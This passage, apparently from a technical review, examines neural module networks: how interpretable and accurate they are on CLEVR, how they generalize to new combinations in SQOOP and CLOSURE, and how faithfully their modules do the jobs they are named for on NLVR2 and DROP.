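$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_m w_m^{(t)} A_m^{(t)}$$

It averages the pointers too. If Find has a weight of 0.9 and Transform 0.1, the average pointer is mostly at the slot Find used and partly at the slot below, because Transform removed a map before adding one. A further softmax step is meant to keep the pointer close to a single slot. To get the answer, it sums the scores from Answer and Compare over all steps, weighted by $w^{(t)}$. Every operation is smooth, so ordinary training on answers can adjust the controller and the modules together.

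Without layout labels, this system reached 93.0% on CLEVR, compared with 69.0% for End-to-End Module Networks. The generic modules did not converge in that setting. With expert layouts, the stack version scored 96.5%.

An average of nine modules would be hard to interpret, but the weights became concentrated during training. Even without labels, the weights at the average step were about as concentrated as if a single module had more than 98% of the total. When Hu and colleagues kept only the top module at each step, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%, so a list of the top modules is a nearly complete account of the computation. The highlighted words are a less reliable record. The controller averages vectors from an LSTM that processes the question in both directions, so the vector for "blue" can also carry information about the rest of the question.

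### What people understood

Researchers had often called modular networks interpretable without testing this with people. Hu and colleagues ran a study with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They paid 50 cents per example and did not report how many workers took part.

For comparison they chose MAC, from Hudson and Manning's *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018). MAC also works in steps, attending to the words and the picture at each one, but it repeats one general-purpose cell rather than using a set of named modules. It scored 98.9% on CLEVR without program labels.

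In one task, the workers saw 200 examples from each model and rated how clear the steps were, from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear"). Each example showed the final answer and, for every step, the words, attention maps and (for the stack network) module names. In the other task, the workers didn't see the answer and had to judge from the steps whether the model had got it right. Half of the 200 examples for each model were failures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

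| Model | Average clarity (1–4) | Success or failure judged correctly | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack network, no layout labels | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. People clearly found the modular network easier to follow than MAC. Some of the difference may be due to the number of steps, because MAC always used 12, more than the modular network needed on average.

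The results on predicting failure are much weaker. Only the version without layout labels was clearly better than guessing, and its lead over MAC was 12 examples out of 200, which could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues concluded that their model was more interpretable by both measures, but the data hardly support this for predicting failure.

People were worst at recognizing the failures of the version they rated clearest, with accuracy consistent with guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained to imitate expert layouts may produce an intuitive layout that doesn't reflect how it solves the problem. The difference between the two versions is uncertain, however, and another possible explanation is that the more accurate version makes fewer mistakes and those that remain are harder to spot. Either way, people's sense that they understood the steps was a poor guide to whether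 they could use them to spot failures.

### Allowing only readable messages

Mascharka and colleagues returned to hand-designed modules, aiming to keep the accuracy of the generic ones. They reused Johnson and colleagues' program generator and list of functions, and trained on CLEVR's correct programs. Their main change was to make every module that locates objects output a single attention mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each position. The next module multiplies the picture's features by this mask, so it can't learn to ignore the mask. The "and" module takes the smaller of two masks' values at each position, and the "or" module takes the larger. Neither has any parameters to learn.

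As in the 2015 modules, the values in a mask don't have to add up to 1, so two cars can each get as much attention as one car would alone.

The first version scored 98.7%, but its masks had a faint haze over the background. The haze had no effect on later modules or the answers, so training on answers did nothing to remove it. Mascharka and colleagues added a small penalty for all attention, and accuracy fell to 98.5%. They then saw that the masks blurred neighboring objects together and doubled the resolution of the grid, and accuracy rose to 99.1%.

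They also scored the masks, which earlier work on module networks had not done. On 1,000 new pictures with 10,000 questions, they checked whether the center of each attended region fell on an object that the module should have selected. Precision, the share of attended regions that were correct, was 0.41 at first, 0.90 with the penalty and 0.98 with the finer grid. Recall, the share of the correct objects that the masks picked out, rose over the same three steps from 0.86 to 0.92 to 0.99. This is the best evidence from the period that modules can perform the functions they are named for.

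However, the scores cover only the modules that find objects by a property. For the modules that handle relations such as "left of", the only evidence is a few example pictures. The modules that read off a color, compare two properties, or count still output many grids of unlabeled numbers. Mascharka and colleagues argue that this is no problem, because an idea like "what shape" has no location to highlight. That is reasonable for shape, but a counting module could output a single number. As it is, a person can check which objects went into the count but not how the network counted them.

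### A rival without modules

By then the accuracy argument for modules was already in trouble. In September 2017, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, reported 97.7% on CLEVR with a network that has the same structure for every question and needs no programs in training. A recurrent network reads the question and produces two numbers, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$, for each feature map $F_c$ in an ordinary image network. (A feature map records how strongly some feature is present at each position.) The image network then uses

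$$\gamma_c F_c + \beta_c$$

in place of $F_c$. A $\gamma_c$ of zero switches a feature off, a large one amplifies it, and a negative one reverses it. With four blocks of 128 maps, the question influences the picture's processing through 1,024 numbers and nothing else. Even a version with a single block scored 93.5%.

| System | Programs or layouts in training | CLEVR accuracy | Readable at each step |
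|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End Module Networks | yes | 83.7% | module name, words, attention map |
| Generic modules | 700,000 | 96.9% | module name |
| Stack network | no | 93.0% | main module, words, attention map |
| Transparency by Design | yes | 99.1% | module name, and a mask for modules that locate objects |
| FiLM | no | 97.7% | nothing by design |
| MAC | no | 98.9% | words, attention map |

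Johnson and colleagues had argued that complex reasoning might require a compositional structure in the model itself. FiLM showed that CLEVR, at least, did not require one. Transparency by Design later scored 0.2 points higher than MAC, but it learned from correct programs, while MAC learned only from answers. Among networks trained only on answers, the non-modular ones were about five points ahead.

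Modules could also be a handicap. Johnson and colleagues had asked people to write questions that would stump "a smart robot", and tuned their program generator on about 18,000 of them. Their system then answered 66.6% of such questions correctly, while FiLM, tuned on the same questions, answered 75.9%. A question like "What color is the object with a unique shape?" needs a function that the modular system doesn't have, whereas FiLM can rescale its features in ways that no one planned. The remaining performance argument for modules was the hope that they would handle new combinations of familiar parts better, which researchers tested separately.

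Perez and colleagues found something like modules in their own network. In a version with six blocks, they plotted the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values for 3,000 questions. In the first block, the values were similar for questions about the same property, such as those asking for a color and those comparing two colors. In the last block, they were similar for questions with the same operation. They called this "a sort of function-based modularity without an architectural prior". It shows that the network treats similar questions alike, but doesn't show that separate parts do separate work.

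FiLM did less to weaken the interpretability argument for modules. Its designers could show which regions of the picture the final classifier used, but the network produced no series of intermediate results for a person to follow. MAC is a stronger rival because its steps are also readable. Compared with MAC, modules add names and a restricted set of operations. The Mechanical Turk study found that people liked these additions, but it found no reliable improvement in their ability to tell when the network was wrong.

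Making modules readable also required either giving up some accuracy or supplying more labels. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) still lists the need for supervised layouts as a weakness of the approach. The approach's successors, such as ViperGPT and VisProg, have a language model write the program. Even a good layout did not show whether the modules followed it. The mask scores for Transparency by Design come closest to showing this, but its modules were trained with correct programs on scenes of plain colored shapes.

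## Whether modular networks handle combinations they were not trained on

CLEVR's test questions follow the same templates as its training questions, so a network can score well without being able to recombine what it has learned. A person who understands "the same size as the brown cube" and "either a sphere or a cylinder" can also understand a question that combines them, without having seen one before. Researchers call this ability compositional or systematic generalization. Modular networks ought to have it, because they only need to connect familiar modules in a new way. Modules have produced some of their clearest performance gains on tests of this ability, but under rather demanding conditions.

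### All pairs of letters after training on a few

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) isolates this ability with a task called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs). Each picture shows five letters or digits in random places, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. When the answer to "Is A left of F?" is no, the picture still contains both characters, as well as something to the right of A and something to the left of F. A network therefore has to find both characters to answer reliably.

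In the hardest version, each character on the left of a question has a single partner on the right during training. If A's partner is F, the network never trains on the question "Is A left of G?" Training covers 144 of the 5,040 questions, and the test uses the rest. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. Every version has a million training examples, so only the variety of combinations changes.

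The modular networks had three modules of identical design, one for each word of the question, with parameters that depended on the word. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in two main ways:

- tree: `left_of(A(picture), F(picture))`
- chain: `left_of(F(A(picture)))`

When training paired each character with only one partner, the tree answered nearly all the new questions correctly. FiLM, which adjusts an ordinary image network according to the question, got 34.7% wrong, and MAC got 13.7% wrong. The chain did worse than both and barely better than guessing. It failed badly even with 18 partners per character, though it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. The answers of five separately trained chain networks showed little agreement on the new questions.

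The tree and the chain have the same modules, so dividing a network into parts cannot explain the difference between them. A likely explanation is that in the tree, the module for F receives only the picture, so its output can't depend on which character F appears with. In the chain, it receives the output of another character's module, and it was trained on output from very few such modules. Giving every module in the chain direct access to the picture raised the chain's accuracy to about the level of the non-modular networks.

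In 3 of 15 runs, MAC did much better than its average, getting only about 0.5% of the new questions wrong. In successful runs, one of its steps focused on the first character and another on the second, so a network without modules sometimes learned to divide the task correctly on its own.

The tree also had an advantage over the other models because it was given an optimal layout. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) again finds that tree networks generalize better than MAC and FiLM on SQOOP, but cautions that this advantage makes a direct comparison impossible.

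### Taking the help away

Bahdanau and colleagues tested how much this help mattered by letting the network learn the layout. It started with some probability of using the tree, used the chain otherwise, and adjusted the probability during training. The results for the hardest version, using the generic modules that Johnson and colleagues had designed for CLEVR, were:

| Probability of the tree at the start | Probability after training | Errors on new pairs |
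|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.2% |

Training hardly moved the probability, presumably because both layouts can fit the training questions. The network in the middle row had not settled on a layout, despite its low error. It was about 99% accurate when run as a tree and about 60% when run as a chain. Its error was low because its answer averaged the two, and a confident right answer usually outweighs a nearly random one. With 18 partners, the same network's probability of using the tree rose from 50% to 99%. In the hardest version, modules of another design found the tree when its starting probability was 50%, but not when it was 10%. Bahdanau and colleagues consider even 10% generous, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially on harder tasks.

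In another experiment, the tree was fixed but each module learned which words of the question to use. With one partner, this network got 27.2% of the new questions wrong, about twice MAC's error. The runs that generalized well were mostly those in which each character had a module that focused on it. With two partners, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one in ten for MAC. A small increase in variety was therefore enough for the modular network to learn the right inputs, provided it already had the right layout.

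*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) tests a network that has modules but no layout. The network assigns regions of a picture to different modules, which exchange messages over several steps. On the hardest version of SQOOP, it answered 72.9% of the new questions correctly, 5.1 points more than the next best network in the comparison. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when all the modules shared one set of parameters, though this version also had less capacity. The full network's accuracy was still well below the tree's near-perfect score. The comparison also left out MAC, which had an accuracy of 86.3% in 2018.

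### New combinations of CLEVR's own phrases

Every SQOOP question has the same form, whereas *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested CLEVR-trained networks on questions with new structures. CLEVR questions can identify an object by its position ("left of the cube") or by a match with another object ("the same size as the brown cube"), but they use matches in fewer contexts. For example, they never put a match inside an "or". CLOSURE fills seven of these gaps, with 3,600 test questions for each. One question asks how many things are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object. The pictures and words are of the same kind as in CLEVR.

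The table shows percent accuracy on three of the seven tests. Every system listed scored at least 91% on the most similar CLEVR questions.

| System | Match in a comparison | Match inside "or" | Match inside "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| Generic modules, correct programs | 90.7 | 44.8 | 64.9 |
| Vector modules, correct programs | 98.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 |
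| Vector modules, predicted programs | 95.3 | 64.9 | 32.5 |

The third row counts against modularity. The generic modules lost about half their accuracy on the "or" questions, even though they received the correct program, and therefore the correct layout, for every question. Modules of much the same design had generalized almost perfectly in SQOOP's tree. Bahdanau and colleagues leave the reason for this discrepancy open. One difference is that SQOOP's relation module always receives its inputs from two character modules, as it did in training. In CLOSURE, an "or" module can receive a result that began in a "same size" module, which never happened in training. The generic modules pass on large grids of numbers, so later modules can depend on details that change with the source.

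Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that these large outputs hurt generalization, so they designed modules that output a single vector instead of a grid. The vector keeps only the highest value of each feature across the picture. Each new module also receives the picture directly and shares most of its weights with the others. When the researchers made these other changes but kept the grid outputs, the modules did not generalize as well. Limiting what passes between modules therefore seems to have been a key part of the improvement, although the vectors are no easier for a person to read than the grids.

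The bottom row shows that predicting the layout is a separate problem. The network that translates questions into programs was trained on all 700,000 CLEVR examples but often produced wrong programs for the new structures. NS-VQA, a system that predicts a program and then runs it with hand-written code, scored 100% on CLEVR but 33.3% on the "and" test.

Further training that included 36 questions from each test, with answers but no programs, fixed much of this. The vector modules then matched their CLEVR performance on six of the seven tests, but reached only 40.8% on the "and" test because the search almost never tried the right program. MAC rose to 93.0% on that test but stayed 5 to 20 points short of its CLEVR level on most tests. The modular system's success depended on finding the right program, while MAC improved more evenly.

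### How much data a matching structure can save

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, offer a theory of why modules should help. In their model of a modular task, the input $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, and the right answer is a sum of $k$ parts:

$$y(x) = \frac{f_1(U_1^{T}x) + f_2(U_2^{T}x) + \dots + f_k(U_k^{T}x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Each $U_j$ reduces the $m$ numbers to a short list of $b$ numbers, and $f_j$ depends only on that list. If $b = 1$, each part depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The modular network has the same form, with a small neural network in place of each $f_j$.

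If ten examples are enough to learn a function of one number, covering nine dimensions equally finely takes $10^9$ examples. Learning nine separate functions of one number takes far fewer, provided that the network already applies them to the right nine weighted sums.

To make this exact, Boopathy and colleagues treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification. For a monolithic network with $p$ parameters, one output and $n$ training examples, where $n$ is at least $p + 2$, their expected test error works out to

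$$c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}}\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

where $c$ and $\Omega$ are constants. For a modular network, $b$ replaces $m$ in the exponent and nothing else changes. With their fitted value of $\Omega = 1.57$, a thousand parameters and unlimited data, the error for $m = 9$ is $0.89c$ in the monolithic case and $0.012c$ in the modular case with $b = 1$. They conclude that a monolithic network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $m$, while the number for a modular network does not depend on $m$.

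That second claim is slightly too strong. The proof assumes more than $mb$ parameters, and the error does not depend on $m$ only when there is more data than parameters. The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to $m$, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

### Pointing the modules at the right inputs

The theory describes what a modular network can achieve, but ordinary training may not get there, as Mittal and colleagues had found. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training, to find out what each module should look at. For a candidate projection $\hat{U}$, they calculate how large a model's weights would have to be to fit the training data exactly, then adjust $\hat{U}$ to make those weights smaller. The quantity they minimize is

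$$y^{T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the training answers and each entry of $\mathbf{K}$ measures how similar two training inputs look through the projection.

For two inputs with answers 1 and −1, the quantity is 20 if the projection makes them look almost identical (a similarity of 0.9) and about 2.2 if it makes them look different (a similarity of 0.1). The rule thus favors projections that separate inputs with different answers. Boopathy and colleagues repeat the search from a new random start for each module, then train the whole network in the usual way.

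Boopathy and colleagues first tested their new rule on sums of sine waves, where each part of the sum depended on one weighted sum of the inputs. They measured how many examples a network needed to reach a fixed error. Modular networks trained with the rule needed the fewest examples. Without it, they needed more than monolithic networks, even though their architecture exactly matched the form of the task. Even with the rule, the number of examples still rose with the dimension, contrary to the theory. They attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

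The ordering was different in a variant where each part depended on the input's distance from some point, and the ordinary modular network did better than the monolithic one. With five dimensions and 1,000 examples, the test error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 with the rule.

Their other task, Compositional CIFAR-10, joins several small photographs into one long list of numbers and requires the network to assign each photograph to one of ten classes, such as cat, airplane or ship. In one version with six photographs, the test used only combinations of classes that had not occurred in training. The monolithic network correctly classified 42.6% of the photographs, the ordinary modular network 45.3% and the network with the new rule 49.9%. The rule had directed modules to single photographs before the network was trained on the task.

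This is good evidence that the rule finds the task's parts, but weaker evidence about how modular networks handle new combinations. In the standard version, which allows the same combinations in training and test, the three scores were 42.9%, 45.7% and 50.5%. Withholding combinations lowered every network's score by less than a percentage point, including the monolithic one's, so most of the advantage of modularity came from recognizing photographs better overall. The designers had also given all the modules identical weights, since the task is the same for each photograph.

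### The match between network and task

In all these experiments, modules helped most when their connections and inputs matched the structure of the task. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) formalizes this with a computer-checked proof that a network generalizes to new combinations if and only if its structure follows the steps of the task and its internal representations are unambiguous and minimal.

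The paper's example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step gives $z = 1$ if the first two inputs differ and $z = 0$ otherwise, and the second step compares $z$ with the third input in the same way. Training covers all eight cases except 100 and 110. A network with the right two steps can answer 100 if it gives the pairs 10 and 01 the same $z$, because it has already learned the answer to 010. If it gives them different values, the second step has been trained on the value for 10 only when the third input is 1, so nothing in training determines the answer when the third input is 0. The need to give equivalent pairs the same value is consistent with what happened in CLOSURE, where modules with the right layout failed until the researchers restricted what they could pass on.

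Networks seldom find such a structure on their own. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that ordinary training misses clean compositional solutions even when the task allows them, except within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) found a penalty that makes a monolithic network split into separate channels, one for each independent part of a task. But the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of parts. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples that lie close together in every dimension, which modules were supposed to make unnecessary. Networks that had separate channels from the start generalized well beyond their training data. The rule that Boopathy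 and colleagues devised addresses an easier problem, because its architecture already assumes that the task is a sum of small functions.

Architecture can still make a large difference in modern image models. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 of them for *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They report that their design, Attribute Invariant Networks, improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard models. It needed 16% more parameters, whereas fully disentangled models, which keep an object's attributes separate, needed 600% more.

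More varied training data can provide some of the same benefit as imposed modules. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that accuracy falls by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and that adding new combinations to the training data helps but adding more examples of the same ones doesn't solve the problem. The same pattern had appeared on SQOOP, where MAC's error fell from 13.7% with one partner per character to 0.5% with 18, using a million training examples each time. Imposed modules are therefore most useful when the training data cover few of the possible combinations and the designer already knows how the task divides.

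## Whether modules do the jobs their names suggest

Tests on new combinations measure only whether the answers are right. A network that answers well may still divide the work in a way that does not match its layout. Researchers had seldom measured this until 2020, when Subramanian and colleagues carried out the first systematic test. They marked what each module should output for several hundred examples and compared this with the trained modules' outputs. They tested one network on photographs and another on text.

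### Photographs and football reports

The photographs come from NLVR2, which Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*. Each of its 107,292 examples pairs a sentence with two photographs, and the task is to decide whether the sentence is true of them. One sentence says that the left picture has more birds than the right one. Workers saw four pairs of similar photographs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two, so the sentence alone gives no clue to the answer.

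The text questions come from *DROP* (2019), by Dua, Wang and colleagues, a set of 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of which report American football games. The workers who wrote the questions could submit only those that an existing system got wrong. A typical question is "Who threw the longest touchdown pass?", which requires a reader to find all the touchdown passes, compare their lengths and look up a name. Answers are usually scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the right one, and is zero if the numbers in them differ. Experts scored 96.4%, and the best system at the time scored 32.7%.

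Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, designed modules for such questions. A field goal is a scoring kick, and game reports usually give its length in yards. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" the layout is:

`relocate(find-max-num(filter(find)))`

The `find` module compares "field goal" with every word of the passage and outputs weights that add up to 1. The weights should be high on each mention of a field goal. `filter` should keep the weight only on kicks in the second quarter, `find-max-num` should move it to the longest of those kicks, and `relocate` should move it from that kick to the kicker. Other modules output weights over numbers, dates or counts from 0 to 9.

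Some of these modules leave little to learn. `find-max-num` uses a learned module, `find-num`, to link each kick to its length, and then applies a fixed formula. It computes the probability that each length $N_j$ would be the largest of three drawn at random according to the weights:

$$P(\max = N_j) = P(x \le N_j)^3 - P(x \le N_{j-1})^3$$

With equal weights on kicks of 20, 30 and 50 yards, this gives 0.04, 0.26 and 0.70, so most of the weight moves to the longest kick. If find had marked only the 50-yard kick, the formula would return that kick with a weight of 1. The answer is right either way, but the network gives it a higher probability when find has already picked out the longest kick, so the loss is lower. On questions about the longest kick, training on answers can therefore favor merging the two steps.

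Gupta and colleagues noticed a version of this problem, in which a question about the shortest goal gives no feedback about any other goal. They therefore used simple rules to label the outputs of `find-num` and `find-date` for 5% of the training questions. For a question about the longest touchdown, for example, the rule finds every mention of "touchdown" in the passage and assumes that the number nearest each mention is that touchdown's length. On the part of DROP that their modules cover, their network reached an F1 of 77.4, compared with 76.5 for MTMSN, the best monolithic network they tested. On all of DROP, a version with extra arithmetic scored 65.4 and MTMSN scored 72.8. They also found that training on questions the modules could not handle made the modules worse at their intended jobs, because training adjusted them to fit those questions anyway.

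### Scoring each module's output

Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness, or how well modules do the jobs they are named for. In these tests they always supplied the correct layout, so that a parser's mistakes would not count against the modules.

For photographs, an object detector proposes 36 boxes per picture, and each module gives every box a probability. The researchers drew the correct boxes by hand for 536 examples. A proposed box matches a hand-drawn one if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the boxes a module selects, meaning those it gives a probability above 0.5, that match a hand-drawn box. Recall is the share of the hand-drawn boxes that the module finds. F1 combines the two:

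$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the earlier example of `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, `find` selected only the black one of the two dogs, `filter` passed it on unchanged, and the count was still right. `find` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67. `filter` gets a perfect score although it did nothing, because the measure scores only a module's output, not how the module changed its input. A low score for `find` can therefore mean that `filter` is doing nothing.

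The sentence "All the dogs are black" should expose this fault, since its layout compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. If find selected only the black dog and the other modules worked properly, both counts would be 1 and the answer would wrongly be "true". But Subramanian and colleagues show a network that correctly answers "false" even though the outputs of both find and filter are wrong. Even a question that seems to check one module against another may not reveal a fault, because other modules can compensate for it.

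For text, they marked the correct phrases for 215 questions and scored each module by

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the correct phrases and $p_j$ is the weight on word $j$. Lower scores are better. If the passage has two touchdowns and find puts half its weight on each, the score is about 1.4 (with natural logarithms). If it puts 0.98 on one and 0.01 on the other, the score is about 4.6.

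The score is harder to interpret than F1 because its best possible value depends on how many phrases the module has to mark. The weights add up to 1, so the score for $N$ phrases can be no lower than $N \log N$, which is about 5.5 for four phrases. A score of 6 could be nearly perfect for a question with four touchdowns but poor for a question with one. The text scores can be used to compare networks on the same questions, but they don't measure how close a network is to complete faithfulness.

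### More faithful modules for photographs

The image network builds on LXMERT, a monolithic network pretrained on pictures and text. LXMERT encodes the whole sentence together with the boxes, and the modules work on its output. LXMERT alone got 71.7% of the answers right.

| Network | Answers correct | Faithfulness (F1), all modules | Find only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
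| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-based count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-based count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph-based count, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-based count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Best score the proposed boxes allow | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The network in the first row was nearly as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules were close to useless as an explanation. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the examples, only 7% of the boxes its modules selected matched a hand-drawn one. For the sentence "there are three people", the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the count module still returned three.

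The design of the count module made this possible. It multiplies the image features of each box by the box's probability, adds up the results and feeds the sum to a small network that outputs a number. Because this network has access to the image features, it can learn to recognize objects itself, and the find module then gets little useful feedback from the answers. A simpler count module adds up only the probabilities. It has no parameters, so training can improve the answers only by improving the probabilities. But it counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The graph-based count module, a design from 2018, has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to merge overlapping boxes and discount unlikely ones, still without the image features. Changing the count module alone raised the faithfulness of the find module from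 0.12 to 0.31.

The next change limits which words affect each module. In `filter[red](find[car])`, `find` is supposed to receive only the word "car". However, LXMERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" can also encode that the car is red. `find` can then select only the red cars, which leaves `filter` with nothing to do. For "the llamas in both images are eating", `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because it was searching for eating llamas and there were none. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the other words before LXMERT computed the vector, `find` selected the llamas. This improved faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, because context also helps a network interpret words.

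They also trained find and filter in advance on labeled outputs from GQA, another set of questions about photographs, where questions like "Are there any red cars?" come with layouts and the locations of objects. This required no labels for NLVR2 and did not reduce accuracy. Together, the two changes raised faithfulness by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate effects (0.05 and 0.08).

The best network was 2.5 points less accurate than the first, which Subramanian and colleagues reasonably consider a small loss for the gain in faithfulness. Its faithfulness was still only about half of what the boxes allowed. The exact level depends on how one averages the scores and judges near misses. With three other scoring methods, the best network scored between 0.38 and 0.62 and the first between 0.11 and 0.39, but the best network was well ahead each time.

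Scores also varied widely between words around the average of 0.47. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71, but rolls of toilet paper scored 0.22 and safety pins 0.05. Someone who tried the network on a few pictures of dogs would greatly overestimate it. The relocate module, which often has to mark something small such as a tongue, did not improve at all on the main measure.

### What helped and hurt in the text network

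Subramanian and colleagues reused the text modules and trained them on all of DROP. They added modules for addition and subtraction, and one called `extract-answer`, which picks an answer directly from the encoded passage.

| Text network | Answer F1 | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *No layouts in training* | | |
| With `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |
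| *Layouts for 4,000 training questions* | | |
| No labels for module outputs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Labels for some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Gupta and colleagues had already warned against modules like `extract-answer`. When the layout consists of this module alone, the other modules learn nothing from the question, and the network that encodes the text learns to do the reasoning internally, where nobody can follow it. The module does help with questions that the named modules can't express. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer F1 by 2.7 points. The question encoder in the 2015 system posed a similar problem because it provided a second route to the answer that the layout did not describe.

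Labels for module outputs improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) without reducing answer F1, which rose slightly. The labels covered only `find-num` and `find-date`, but the scores of `find` and `filter` also improved, probably because their outputs feed into the labeled modules. The network trained with correct layouts but without output labels was less faithful than either network trained without layouts.

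Subramanian and colleagues report that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" without the sorting and comparison modules, and conclude that such modules are crucial. Lower scores are better, and among the networks trained with layouts, only the one with output labels beats 8.4, with a score of 6.5. The network without output labels scores 11.2. The paper does not name the baseline, and *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language* (Gupta, 2021) repeats the same table and wording. The conclusion holds if the network missing the modules also had output labels. This is the likelier reading, since removing the modules would otherwise have made the network more faithful. The argument behind the conclusion is sound either way, because without `find-max-num`, the layout for the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, and `find` can answer correctly only by doing the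 sorting itself.

### Faithfulness and new combinations

If modules do their own jobs, they should work when a new layout combines them differently. Subramanian and colleagues ran three tests of this on photographs, holding out layouts with more than seven modules, layouts with two or more filter modules, and layouts that combine a filter module with the module for relations between objects. The more faithful networks did not consistently do better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

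The result was the reverse on text. The researchers trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than", tested it on minimums and "less than", and supplied the correct layouts. The network's answer F1 was 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

The results probably differ because the tests require different things. A find module trained only on questions about the longest kick can learn to mark just that kick. If the layout then asks for the shortest, `find-min-num` receives only the longest kick and cannot pick the right one. If find marks every kick, `find-min-num` works immediately, because it uses the same kind of fixed formula as `find-max-num`. A network that takes the shortcut therefore fails this test, and the labels prevent that shortcut. The tests on photographs did not penalize a similar shortcut. The least faithful network could rely on LXMERT,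 which encodes the whole sentence, and on a count module with access to the image features. This made it close to a monolithic network with good pretraining, which may handle a longer sentence without help from its layout.

Faithfulness improves generalization when the new task depends on correct intermediate results. In SQOOP, for example, a character module works in new pairs only if its output does not depend on what it was paired with before. When the network can reach the answer another way, its accuracy on new combinations is weak evidence about what its modules do.

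### Making related questions agree

Labels for module outputs are expensive, and simple rules can supply them for only a few modules. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found a cheaper substitute. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both require finding all the field goals in the passage. The two find modules should therefore produce the same output, whatever it is, and the researchers added a loss for any disagreement:

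$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the outputs of find for the two questions, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, equal to zero when they are identical. The comparison doesn't require the correct output, or even the answer to the second question. Some question pairs already existed in DROP. Simple templates produced others, such as "What were the field goals?" as a partner for "Who kicked the longest field goal?", and a network that writes questions produced the rest.

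With all of these pairs, the faithfulness score fell from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better), and the answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above MTMSN's 72.8. The network and its training data differed from those in the 2020 study, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

A smaller experiment with questions about maximums, minimums and counts showed how the loss works:

| Question types with added pairs | Faithfulness score (lower is better) | Answer F1 on counting questions |
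|---|---|---|
| None | 110.4 | 36.2 |
| Maximum and minimum | 56.5 | 39.7 |
| Maximum and count | 99.2 | 43.0 |
| All three | 25.9 | 58.8 |

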